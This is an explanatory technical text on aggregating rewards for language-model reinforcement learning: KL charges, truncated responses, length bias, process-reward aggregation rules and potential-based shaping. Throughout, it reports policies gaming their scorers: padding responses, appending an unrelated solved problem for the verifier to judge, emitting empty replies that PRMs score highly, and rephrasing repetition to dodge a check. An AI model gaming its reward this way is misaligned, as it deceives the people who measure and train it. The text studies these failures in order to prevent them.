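Discounting would make the return depend on length again. With γ = 0.99, a score of 2 that arrives 50 tokens later contributes 1.21 to the return at the first token, and one that arrives 200 tokens later contributes 0.27. Discounting would therefore favor short responses when scores are positive and long ones when scores are negative. Setting γ to 1, as RLHF usually does, avoids this length effect.

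### The KL charge is a sum

The usual KL penalty for drifting from the original model is a charge that accumulates token by token. If pₜ is the probability that the policy gave to token t, and qₜ is the probability that the original model would have given it, a response of T tokens has the total reward

R − β · [log(p₁ / q₁) + log(p₂ / q₂) + … + log(p_T / q_T)],

where R is the reward model's score. The formula combines two aggregation rules, a final score for quality and a sum for drift. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, write the charge as one penalty on the whole response. On average this is the same thing, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum.

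They set β to 0.04. A token that the policy has made twice as likely lowers the reward by 0.04 × log 2 ≈ 0.028, and a token that it has made half as likely raises it by the same amount. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty is never negative, so it resembles a per-step penalty. If the log ratio averages 0.1 per token, every 100 tokens lower the reward by 0.4.

Unlike a fixed penalty per step, this penalty depends on how far the policy has moved from the original model. Tokens to which both models give the same probability add nothing, however many there are. Stopping early can add a large penalty. If the original model would end the response at a given token with a probability of 1%, and the policy does so almost every time, the penalty for that token is 0.04 × log 100 ≈ 0.18. Almost always continuing where the original model would have stopped nine times out of ten adds about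 0.09, and later tokens may add nothing. The best policy for this objective preserves the original odds between any two responses with equal scores, even if one is much longer.

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO instead takes the KL penalty out of the per-step reward and puts it directly into the training objective, which leaves the final score as the only reward. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can then enlarge a small difference in score without enlarging the KL penalty, so the penalty has relatively little influence when scores are close together.

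### Responses without an end token

A language model ends a response by generating a special end token. Training also sets a maximum length, and a response that reaches it is cut off. The reward model can still score the unfinished text, but it was trained on finished responses, so the score may be unreliable. If the reward model also tends to score longer responses higher, cut-off text can score well, and training does little to teach the policy to end its responses.

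A common remedy replaces the reward model's score with a fixed low score, such as −1, when a response has no end token. Because the reward model's scale has no natural zero, −1 may not be low enough. If poor finished answers to a difficult prompt score −3, the policy scores higher by running on to the length limit. Another version subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward model's score, which preserves differences in quality among cut-off responses. Neither version helps when every response in a GRPO group hits the limit, because the penalty is the same for all and disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's average score.

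Developers can also leave overlong responses out of training. Singhal and colleagues replaced them with other samples from the same batch. On WebGPT, a dataset of questions with long answers, this cut the average response from 230 tokens to 127, and an AI judge rated the responses about as highly as before. On their two other datasets, training with this change did not raise the reward.

The limit can hide excess text from the scorer. *CoRe* (2026), a TikTok system unrelated to the fact-checking method *Core* mentioned earlier, uses a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite search queries in light of the last video the user watched. Its reward comes from the search engine's own relevance model, and is higher if the rewrite matches videos users clicked and lower if it matches videos they ignored.

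Rewrites were limited to 30 tokens, and the relevance model scored whatever text fit, so a rewrite that broke off at the limit could score as well as one that ended properly. In an early deployment, rewrites grew longer and more of them hit the limit while the reward kept improving. The team noticed only because it tracked length and cut-offs separately from the reward.

The policy also learned to add words within the limit, appending clauses that named several possible meanings of the query, because the relevance model gave higher scores to this wider coverage of keywords. To correct both problems, the team multiplied the reward by (25 / L)^0.05 for rewrites of more than 25 tokens, where L is the length, and by 0.98 for rewrites that hit the limit. A cut-off rewrite of 30 tokens loses only about 3% of its reward. Yet when the team trained two models on the same week of data, 82% of rewrites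 hit the limit for the model trained without the penalty, compared with 38% for the model trained with it. The penalty also improved the relevance scores slightly.

Such a small penalty may have had a large effect because of the training method. For each query, the team sampled 30 rewrites and trained the model to prefer the best two over the worst two, rather than using PPO. When many rewrites have similar scores, a 3% reduction can change which ones count as best.

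### Reward models that favour longer responses

A final score contains no term for length, but the reward model may have learned to give longer responses higher scores. If each extra token raises the score by b on average, the policy has the same incentive to add tokens as it would under a summed reward of b per token. Padding then raises the KL-penalized reward until b falls below the KL penalty per token.

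Singhal and colleagues measured this effect by training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO on WebGPT and two other preference datasets, Stack (technical questions and answers) and RLCD (conversations with machine-made preferences). They sorted responses by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the rewards before and after training within each group. The last column below shows how much of the reward increase remained when they compared responses of similar length.

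| Dataset | Tokens before | Tokens after | Increase in reward | Share at similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 0.82 | 2% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 0.89 | 53% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 0.94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, nearly all of the increase came from longer responses. The exact figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. In a run with β three times as large, which kept the lengths closer, the share was 15%.

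They then replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and peaked at a target of between 120 and 250 tokens, depending on the dataset. AI judges preferred the resulting responses to the original model's in 56% to 64% of comparisons, within two percentage points of ordinary RLHF on every dataset.

Any preference the judges had for longer responses can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight responses from the original model produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD, but won only 48% and 52% of comparisons. Training on length must therefore have changed something else about the responses. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to add more descriptive text.

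The preference for length was hard to remove. Balancing the WebGPT data so that neither longer nor shorter responses had an advantage stopped the reward model's scores from rising with length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the same change hardly reduced the correlation with length. Tripling β shortened WebGPT responses from 230 tokens to 120 but had almost no effect on length for the other two datasets. An explicit length penalty worked only on RLCD, where it reduced the average from 94 tokens to 72. Judges preferred those shorter responses to the ones from ordinary RLHF in only 44% of comparisons.

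Much stronger scorers can also favor longer responses. Feng and colleagues trained two models of about 8 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. In one set of runs, GPT-5 scored every response. In another, their own system chose a suitable scorer for each task, often a program that checked the answer. They report that training on GPT-5's scores led to responses 30% longer than training on rewards that came partly from such programs.

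Their table of average lengths shows a wider gap. GPT-5's scores led to responses 43% longer than those from their own system for Llama-3.1-8B and 48% longer for Qwen3-8B. They were 33% and 37% longer than the untrained models' responses.

The extra length may have been useful, since the models trained on GPT-5's scores got the highest marks for conversation. But GPT-5 also gave those marks, so they are weak evidence that readers would agree. Not every learned scorer favours longer text. Training with one of the other reward models in the comparison made Llama's responses 4% shorter and Qwen's 21% shorter.

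### Appending a solved problem

A policy can also raise a final score by adding text unrelated to the question. In their main *ScalePRM* experiments, Rahman and colleagues gave a reward only if the response had one answer section, one boxed result and no text after the answer. Without these checks, policies learned to attempt the given problem and then append an unrelated problem with a correct solution, which the verifier judged instead of the attempt. With verifiers that marked each step before giving a verdict, the reward reached its maximum of 1.0 within 50 to 100 training steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero.

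Training with a verifier that gave only a verdict lasted longer, but it also collapsed suddenly after about 400 steps. The exploit doesn't require a single final score, since Zhao and colleagues' policy, described earlier, learned the same one with a reward averaged over tokens. In both cases, the scorer could give a high reward to a response that did not answer the question.

With the format checks in place, the verdict was a useful reward. The best policy averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded for matching the known answers. Much of the benefit seems to have come from the verifier's reasoning before its verdict. The verifier behind the 41.1% accuracy mentioned earlier for the verdict alone first explained its judgement of each step. Accuracy was 34.0% when the verifier marked the steps without explanation, and 33.5% when it did not mark them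 at all.

The wrong format can also lower measured accuracy. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with three different reward models, and in each case its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 32% to zero. The policy had started writing its answers in the format required by another benchmark, so the grading program did not accept them. The reward models had not penalised the wrong format.

### Matching the rule to the step labels

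A PRM scores every step, but a developer can still use only the last score. Whether this makes sense depends, as noted earlier, on what the PRM learned to estimate. Consider two solutions, each scored by a different kind of PRM:

| Solution | What the PRM estimates | Step scores | Last | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution to a hard problem | Chance of success | 0.3, 0.4, 0.7, 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
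| Solution with an early mistake | Correctness of each step | 0.95, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

The correct solution starts with low scores because few attempts at the problem succeed, so only the last score reflects the finished work. In the solution with a mistake, the later steps follow correctly from a wrong step, so the last score does not reflect the error.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested this reasoning by using PRMs to choose among eight answers to each problem. The last score worked clearly better than the minimum or the product for PRMs trained on labels from sampled completions, as in Math-Shepherd, but worse than either for PRMs trained on labels from people or from a language model that judged each step.

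There are exceptions. In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained two PRMs on labels from completions and also used them to choose among eight answers. The last score and the minimum gave almost the same accuracy with the PRM trained on 101,000 examples (69.3% and 69.1%), but the minimum was better with the one trained on 197,000 examples (70.1% against 68.9%).

Their labels may partly explain this. For most steps, the label is 1 if any completion succeeds. Near a suspected error, it is the share of successful completions divided by the model's usual success rate on that problem, capped at 1. If the model normally solves a problem 25% of the time, and two of eight completions succeed after a given step, the label is 0.25 / 0.25 = 1. This adjustment largely removes the problem's difficulty from the label, so the score better reflects whether the step is correct. But Ding and colleagues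 used the same adjustment for the smaller dataset, where the minimum had no advantage.

Zhang and colleagues found that four openly available PRMs gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. For those responses, the minimum and the last score are identical, which makes any difference between the two rules harder to detect.

Best-of-N accuracy is also a weak test of the step scores, because it counts only the final answer, and a solution can reach the right answer despite a flawed step. A PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on completion labels chose slightly better than one trained on human labels, with 65.9% of answers correct against 64.9%. But it did far worse on a benchmark for locating the first wrong step, scoring 40.1 against 56.5.

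### Training on a matched rule

Even a rule that suits the PRM's labels can fail as a training reward. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, using only PRM scores as the reward. Skywork's PRM estimates the chance of success, so they used its score for the last step. The Qwen developers' PRM locates the first error, so they used its minimum score.

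With the Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy on the same problems peaked at 3% to 4%. The policy had learned to write elaborate solutions with flawed reasoning.

To measure how much of the increase came from style, the researchers rephrased the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. These problems were not in the policy's training data.

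| Solutions | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, then rephrased | 0.472 |

Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the total gain of 0.395, or 43%. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, rephrasing lowered the score from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average. The much bigger drop here is good evidence that the policy had found wording that the PRM scores too highly.

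The other 57% of the gain remained after rephrasing, but it probably doesn't reflect much correct reasoning either, given the policy's accuracy on its own training problems. It could come from features that rephrasing preserves, such as the number of steps or a definite final answer. The researchers also searched automatically for short strings of tokens that raise the scores of flawed solutions, and the search worked best against the smaller Skywork PRM.

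With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 steps, and accuracy fell to zero. The policy was writing only a single opening sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Cheng and colleagues' policies gave similarly empty replies when trained with a rule close to the minimum.

The two runs are not a fair comparison of the last score with the minimum, because the PRMs also differ. The Qwen PRM has 7 billion parameters and the Skywork PRM has 1.5 billion, and they were trained to estimate different things. What they estimate may matter more than the aggregation rule, because a one-step reply has the same last score and minimum. A PRM trained to detect errors can score the opening sentence near 1 because it contains no errors, while one that estimates the chance of success should score it much lower on an AIME problem, because announcing a solution barely makes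 one more likely.

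## The lowest score and the product of scores

Adding a step never raises the minimum or the product of scores between 0 and 1. Both rules therefore remove the reward for padding, but even necessary steps can only lower the reward or leave it unchanged.

### How noise penalises long responses

Suppose a solution has n steps, all correct, and the PRM gives each one an independent random score, spread evenly between 0.8 and 1. On average, the n scores divide that range into n + 1 equal gaps, so the expected minimum is 0.8 + 0.2 / (n + 1). The expected product is 0.9ⁿ.

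| Correct steps | Expected mean | Expected minimum | Expected product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 19 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.14 |

The minimum falls by only 0.03 between 4 and 19 steps, but GRPO can turn this into a large difference in advantage. In a large group where half the solutions have 4 steps and half have 19, the standard deviation of the minimum is about 0.028. The short solutions then have an average advantage of about +0.5 and the long ones about −0.5, although every solution is correct.

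Occasional large errors do more damage. If the PRM gives 2% of correct steps a score of 0.2, a 4-step solution has an 8% chance of containing such a step and a 19-step solution has a 32% chance. One such step brings the minimum or the product down to 0.2 or less.

Noise in the step scores also lets a policy raise its reward by merging steps. If the PRM scores long steps about the same as short ones, rewriting 19 steps as 4 raises the expected minimum from 0.81 to 0.84 without changing the argument.

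The maximum has the opposite bias because every extra step is another chance at a high score. In the same example, the expected maximum rises from 0.96 with 4 steps to 0.99 with 19.

### The product as a probability

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggests using the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct as its reward. An ordinary algorithm for summed rewards can then maximise the logarithm of the product, with each step acting as a penalty. The penalty is 0.105 for a step with probability 0.9 and 2.30 for a step with probability 0.1, so about 22 good steps reduce the total as much as one bad step.

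Taking the logarithm of the product can change which policy is best when results vary. Suppose one policy always gets a product of 0.5, while another gets 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.001 otherwise. The riskier policy has the higher average product (0.81 against 0.5) but the lower average logarithm (−0.79 against −0.69).

Some PRMs are trained using this product. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, the probability that a solution has no error is the product of its step scores. Even if those probabilities were exactly right, the product would favour short replies, because a reply that asserts nothing has no errors.

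### The minimum in routing and control

In standard reinforcement learning, the value V of a situation s is the next reward r plus the value of the situation s′ that follows. The simplest version for a minimum replaces the addition:

V(s) = min(r, V(s′)).

Cui and Yu (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Cumulative Objective*, applied this idea to routing data through a network, where the slowest link limits the whole route. In one small network, the sum and the minimum select different routes from s to t:

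| Route | Link capacities | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| s, b, a, d, t | 6, 7, 5, 5 | 23 | 5 |
| s, b, a, c, d, t | 6, 7, 8, 4, 5 | 30 | 4 |

The detour through c adds 7 to the sum but reduces the flow from 5 to 4. It is a form of padding, which the minimum does not reward.

They also trained a policy on CartPole with a reward of −1 when the pole fell and 0 otherwise. They multiplied the value of the next situation by γ = 0.95 so that a later fall would be better than an early one. A fall ten steps away is worth −0.60 and a fall fifty steps away −0.08. The policy learned about as quickly as one trained on the usual sum. On Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a bouncing ball, a policy trained this way learned slightly more slowly and scored somewhat lower. The reward counted only missed balls, so it gave the policy no incentive to aim for more bricks.

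This kind of discounting depends on the zero point. Multiplying by γ brings a negative value up towards zero and a positive value down, so with positive scores it would penalise a low point less for coming early than for coming late. A different form, from work on robot safety by Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, avoids this. The score l(s) is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the policy maximises the smallest margin over time. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the equation for a cost, which uses a maximum. For a margin it becomes

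V(s) = (1 − γ) l(s) + γ min(l(s), V(s′)),

where γ can be read as the chance that the run continues. If the margin is 2 metres now, the next situation is worth 0.5 and γ is 0.9, the value is 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65. Adding a constant to every margin adds the same constant to every value, so the zero point no longer matters. The discount also ensures that repeated updates converge to one answer, which approaches the true minimum as γ approaches 1. Fisac and colleagues used their method to learn safe policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions.

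Random outcomes create another problem, because V(s′) contains no record of earlier scores. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with two steps. The first reward is 1 or −1 by chance. The policy then has a risky action that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. Suppose the alternative is a safe action that gives 0:

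| First reward | Expected minimum, risky action | Expected minimum, safe action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0 |
| −1 | −1.1 | −1 |

The best action depends on the first reward, but the simple equation considers only the future and always favours the risky action.

Their solution gives the policy the lowest score so far, h, as an input. The first step's reward is its score, and each later step's reward is min(0, r − h), where r is that step's score. Scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 become rewards of 0.9, −0.1, −0.5 and 0, which add up to the minimum score, 0.3. Any algorithm that maximises a sum of rewards can then maximise the minimum score. The same method works for a maximum. In a simulated landing task, penalising the highest speed reached gave a better balance between speed and the task's other rewards than penalising the squared speed at every step.

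In most of these tasks, the policy can't improve its reward by stopping. A route has to reach its destination, and letting the pole fall counts as failure. Other work fixes the number of steps in advance, as *Planning with General Objective Functions*, by Wang, Zhong and colleagues, does for safe control. A language model, however, can end its response at almost any point, so it can raise the minimum score by leaving out difficult steps.

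### How PURE assigns credit

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues introduce PURE, a method that uses the minimum score in language-model training. They argue that training should use the same rule as best-of-N selection, which often uses the lowest step score. This is a weak argument for the minimum because the choice of rule tends to have little effect on selection, but their experiments directly test the minimum's effect on training.

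If step w has the lowest score, the return for step t is

- min(rₜ, …, rₙ), if t is at or before w;
- 0, if t is after w.

The step with the lowest score and every step before it receive that score as their return, because the earlier steps led to the worst one. Later steps receive 0 because they did not affect the minimum. For example, scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 give returns of 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.

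To avoid rewriting the training code, they replace each score with

rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

and sum the results as usual. This *softmin* gives low scores more weight, and a smaller temperature T brings the total closer to the true minimum. With T = 0.1, the value used in the main experiments, the step at 0.3 has about 99% of the weight and the four returns are 0.306, 0.304, 0.299 and 0.002.

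The softmin is a weighted mean, so filler can still raise it. Adding six filler steps that each score 0.95 would raise the total from 0.306 to 0.312, and adding a hundred would raise it to 0.390. With T = 1, the total for the original four steps is 0.66, closer to their mean than to their minimum.

Giving later steps a return of zero also makes the sign of the scores matter. Suppose the lowest score so far is 0.3. A final step that scores 0.9 gets a return of 0, while one that scores 0.2 becomes the new minimum and gets 0.2, so the worse step gets the higher return. If the lowest score so far is −0.3, a good final step still gets 0, but one that scores −0.4 gets −0.4. The better step now gets the higher return, but the penalty for the worse one is four times the drop in the minimum. Nägele and colleagues' rewards would give the worse step −0.1 in both cases.

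Cheng and colleagues' PRM can give wrong steps negative scores, so once a response contains a clear mistake, the credit should usually push the policy in the right direction. The problem remains for responses whose scores are all positive, but the experiments don't show how much it matters.

### A response with good plans and bad calculations

The paper illustrates the difference with a nine-step response from training. The first three steps only discuss how to approach the problem, and the other six carry out the solution. The table shows each step's return before subtracting a baseline or the KL penalty. The paper uses T = 1 for simplicity, and the last column applies the same formula with T = 0.1.

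| Step | PRM score | Return, sum | Return, softmin, T = 1 | Return, softmin, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 | −0.66 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 | −0.66 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| 4 (solution) | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 | −0.66 |
| 5 (solution) | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 | −0.66 |
| 6 (solution) | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 | −0.58 |
| 7 (solution) | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
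| 8 (solution) | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 | −0.01 |
| 9 (solution) | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

The sum gives a positive return to every thinking step and a negative return to every solution step, including steps 4 and 6, which the PRM scored well. Training on the sum makes thinking steps more likely and solution steps less likely. The softmin gives every step a negative return, much as an outcome reward would for a wrong solution.

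With T = 1, step 5, the first wrong step, has the lowest return. With T = 0.1, step 5 has the same return as the four good steps before it, and the mistakes in steps 8 and 9 have almost no effect. A closer approximation to the minimum therefore discards much of the information in the step scores.

### Results and confounds

Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems, using a PRM they had trained on Lightman and colleagues' human labels. The scores below are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The last column excludes AMC23, which comes from a school mathematics competition.

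| Training reward | Average accuracy | Without AMC23 |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 39.5% | 37.5% |
| Right answers | 48.3% | 45.3% |
| PRM, minimum | 49.3% | 45.4% |
| PRM, minimum + right answers on a tenth of problems | 53.3% | 46.0% |

With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and average accuracy fell to about 30% by step 80. Rewarding right answers on a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse. With the minimum score, both runs remained stable past step 200, but the exploit described earlier took over the PRM-only run around step 270. Training with the PRM and the minimum score matched the MATH-500 accuracy of training on right answers alone in about 30% as many steps.

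The highest average depends heavily on AMC23, which has only 40 problems. The model trained with the combined reward solved 33 of them and the model trained with the reward for right answers solved 24, which accounts for 4.5 of the 5 points between their averages. The combined reward also did better on two other models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points, so its advantage is probably real but smaller than 5 points. The more useful result is arguably that it matched the reward for right answers while using a tenth of the answers.

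The researchers saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and reported the best one. This can inflate scores on small benchmarks, and it means that a run that later collapses is still reported with its earlier score. They also halved the learning rate when training on PRM scores alone.

These choices don't explain the collapse at step 25, but the size of the rewards might contribute. In the example above, the first step's return is 2.54 under the sum and −0.66 under the softmin with T = 0.1. A larger process reward also carries more weight against the KL penalty and the reward for correct answers. The researchers did not test a sum scaled down to the same range. When they kept the minimum but doubled the process rewards, training of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B collapsed at step 365, which suggests that scale matters.

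Comparing temperatures gives little support for making the approximation as close as possible. After 230 steps, average accuracy was 45.6% with T = 0.1 and 42.8% with both T = 0.01 and T = 1. Four problems on two small benchmarks account for 2.3 points of the 2.8-point difference between T = 0.1 and T = 0.01. The scores listed for T = 0.1 also exactly match those in the main results for a run without rewards for right answers, so one of the labels may be wrong.

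How long the protection lasts depends on the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* used the same credit assignment method with two other PRMs. With the one trained on human labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exploited the scores so quickly that the researchers could not evaluate it. With the one trained without human labels, exploitation was less frequent and less severe, but still occurred.

### Three exploits and a collapse

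The exploits that Cheng and colleagues found had different causes. When rewards were summed, the policy learned to think without solving the problem. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps naming identities that might help but never calculated the value. Gao and colleagues' 146-point solution similarly contained headings without calculations.

The second exploit, putting a whole solution into one step, came from the per-step baseline described earlier. The training program split steps at blank lines, so the policy stopped writing them. In one such response, it calculated the median of a triangle as √545, when the right answer is 30.

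Using the minimum score as the reward encourages the third exploit, the "Thank you." replies described earlier. Every run trained only on PRM scores eventually ended up producing these replies. The researchers suggest that a PRM that writes out its judgement might detect them.

The run with doubled process rewards collapsed differently. At step 361, some long, highly repetitive responses began to reach the right answer and earn the full reward for it. Five updates later, accuracy had dropped sharply. Withholding that reward from repetitive responses did not help much, because the policy learned to repeat itself in different words, which the repetition check missed.

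The minimum does little to discourage repetition, since a repeated sentence that scores above the weakest step does not lower the minimum. Adding many such sentences could raise the softmin slightly, though the experiment does not show that this caused the repetition.

### When one step decides the reward

When the reward is the lowest step score, improving any step except the worst doesn't change the reward. Suppose a solution has two mistakes that each score 0.3 and two good steps that each score 0.9. Correcting one mistake, which raises its score to 0.9, triples the product from about 0.07 to 0.22 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. A policy that makes several mistakes on hard problems therefore gets no extra reward for correcting one of them.

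The whole reward also depends on how accurately the PRM scored the lowest-scoring step. *VeriGate* (2026) objects to combining step scores into a single reward because one biased score can distort the reward for a whole response. It instead credits each step with the scores of the steps that follow, which reduces the effect of any single error. But summing positive scores can bring back the incentive to pad responses unless another part of the reward limits it.

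Errors in the labels can make the minimum too low. Labels from sampled completions can overrate wrong steps, as noted earlier, but *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) explains that they can also underrate a correct step because the model made a mistake later. Averaging would let these errors partly cancel, but a single correct step with too low a score can determine the minimum.

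The minimum score also gives a policy no credit for correcting its own mistakes. Suppose the steps of a solution score 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.95, and the third step corrects a mistake in the second. The minimum is 0.2, the same as if the policy had stopped right after the mistake. A policy that tries an approach, rejects it and finds a better one can therefore score lower than a policy that never tried the hard part.

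*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels each prefix of a solution, rather than each step on its own, and counts a prefix as wrong if it contains an error. If a PRM followed this definition exactly, its scores would never rise after a mistake, so the last score would always equal the minimum. The definition suits a proof that has to be valid from start to finish, but it suits exploratory reasoning less well, because useful work often includes mistakes that the model later repairs.

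Rewarding right answers can restore the incentive to recover, just as it deterred stopping early in the earlier worked example.

### Comparisons with other rules

Li, Wang and colleagues, who presented *Step-GRPO* at AAAI 2026, say the minimum can also give too much weight to detours. Their alternative, *step attention*, is a weighted average. A step's weight increases with its score and with a bonus of 1/√(i + 1), where i is the step's index counting from 0, so early steps count for more. The method then divides the average by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps, to discourage long responses.

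Step attention gives the weakest step the least weight, whereas PURE gives it the most. For scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the step scoring 0.3 gets only about 1% of the weight, compared with 25% under an ordinary mean and 99% under PURE. The full solution gets a reward of about 0.46, while stopping after two steps gets 0.57 and a single empty sentence scored at 0.99 gets 0.75. Step attention therefore also favours truncation, and relies on the separate reward for right answers to prevent it.

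Li and colleagues compared step attention with the minimum, mean and maximum on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reported that it gave higher accuracy and shorter responses. The maximum produced almost no improvement during training. Responses grew steadily longer under all three simpler rules. Extra steps cannot raise a minimum, so the growth under that rule must have come from something else, perhaps the reward for right answers.

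The comparison doesn't isolate the weighting, because step attention also includes a length penalty. The minimum is at a further disadvantage because the PRM was a Skywork model, whose scores suit the last-step rule better. The paper's best result is 36.7% on AIME 2024, up from 28.7% for the starting model, but that is 11 of 30 problems and not a direct comparison with the minimum.

Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, compared more of the rules in training. Their policy reads a faulty program and writes a test for it. The test succeeds if its input exposes the fault and its predicted output is correct. The response has fixed stages for analysing the bug, designing the test and predicting the output, so the policy has little room to gain reward by adding or removing steps.

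| Training reward | Successful tests |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 25.17% |
| Last step score | 23.80% |
| Mean step score | 24.71% |
| Product of step scores | 25.86% |
| Minimum step score | 26.77% |
| Separate advantage for each step | 27.69% |

The order fits how their PRM was trained. They kept only training examples in which labels from sampled completions agreed with another model's judgement of every step. The scores should therefore reflect whether each step is valid, which suits the minimum and the product. But the minimum beat the mean by only nine of 437 test tasks, and each percentage has a sampling error of about two points. PROSE found a much larger advantage for the minimum over the mean on medical questions, where the policy could change the number of steps.

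## Rewarding the change from one step to the next

The rules so far combine the scores themselves. A policy can instead earn the change in score at each step. Suppose a PRM estimates the chance of success at 0.5 from the problem alone, and at 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9 after the four steps of a solution. The rewards for the four steps are +0.1, 0, −0.3 and +0.6, which add up to 0.4. This sum *telescopes*, meaning that every score in between is added once and subtracted once, which leaves only the last score minus the starting one.

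Filler that leaves the estimate at 0.9 earns nothing, however long it is. Splitting a step in two doesn't raise the total reward either, because the changes across the two halves add up to the original change. Unlike the minimum, this rule also rewards repairing a mistake. The fourth step earns back the 0.3 that the third step lost.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng and colleagues gave the general form in 1999. A designer chooses a *potential* Φ, which assigns a number to every situation, such as an estimate of how close it is to the goal. A move from situation s to situation s′ then earns, on top of the task's own reward,

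F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is optimal with this extra reward exactly when it is optimal without it. The extra reward lowers every policy's value from state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

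Over a run of N steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The changes in potential add up to the last state's potential minus the first's, so a loop earns nothing from them. Suppose a bicycle moves along a line of positions towards a goal, with a reward of −1 per move and no discounting. If each move forward also earns a bonus of 3, a move forward and back is worth (3 − 1) − 1 = +1, and enough of these round trips outweigh any reward for reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 per position, the move back also loses 3, so the round trip is worth 2 − 4 = −2, the same as without the added reward. Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle circled because their reward included a bonus for moving towards the goal but no penalty for moving away.

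The γ in the formula also prevents the policy from gaining reward by going back and forth. If training discounts at 0.99 but the reward is Φ(s′) − Φ(s), raising the potential by 3 and immediately lowering it again yields 3 − 2.97 = 0.03, and the policy can repeat this. With γ included, moving from potential 0 to 3 yields 2.97, and the return trip loses 3, which discounting reduces to 2.97, so the two cancel.

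The potential can change how fast the policy learns. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given these extra rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potential as its estimate of future reward. The potential therefore acts as a first guess at that reward, and a poor guess helps little. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) found that a simulated humanoid learned to run only marginally faster with potential-based shaping than with ordinary shaping, but that learning was less sensitive to the size of the added rewards.

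Designers can also put existing bonuses into this form. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) did so with exploration bonuses, and this stopped policies in small grid worlds from settling on a suboptimal solution.

### Paying the policy for where it stops

The policy can affect the final potential but not the starting one. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows the consequence with two end states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential, the total reward is 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second. Whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1, the policy that maximizes this total chooses the first, even though its original reward is 0.

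The remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever a run stops. The last move then takes back whatever potential the policy has built up. Cancelling the shaping reward on the last move is not enough, because the same difference in potential can exist one move earlier. Grześ applies the condition to runs that hit a step limit too, since the policy's actions determine where it is when time runs out. (If training bootstraps at the limit, as Pardo and colleagues recommend, it should keep the ordinary potential there. The shaped value estimate is lower by exactly Φ, so the two cancel.)

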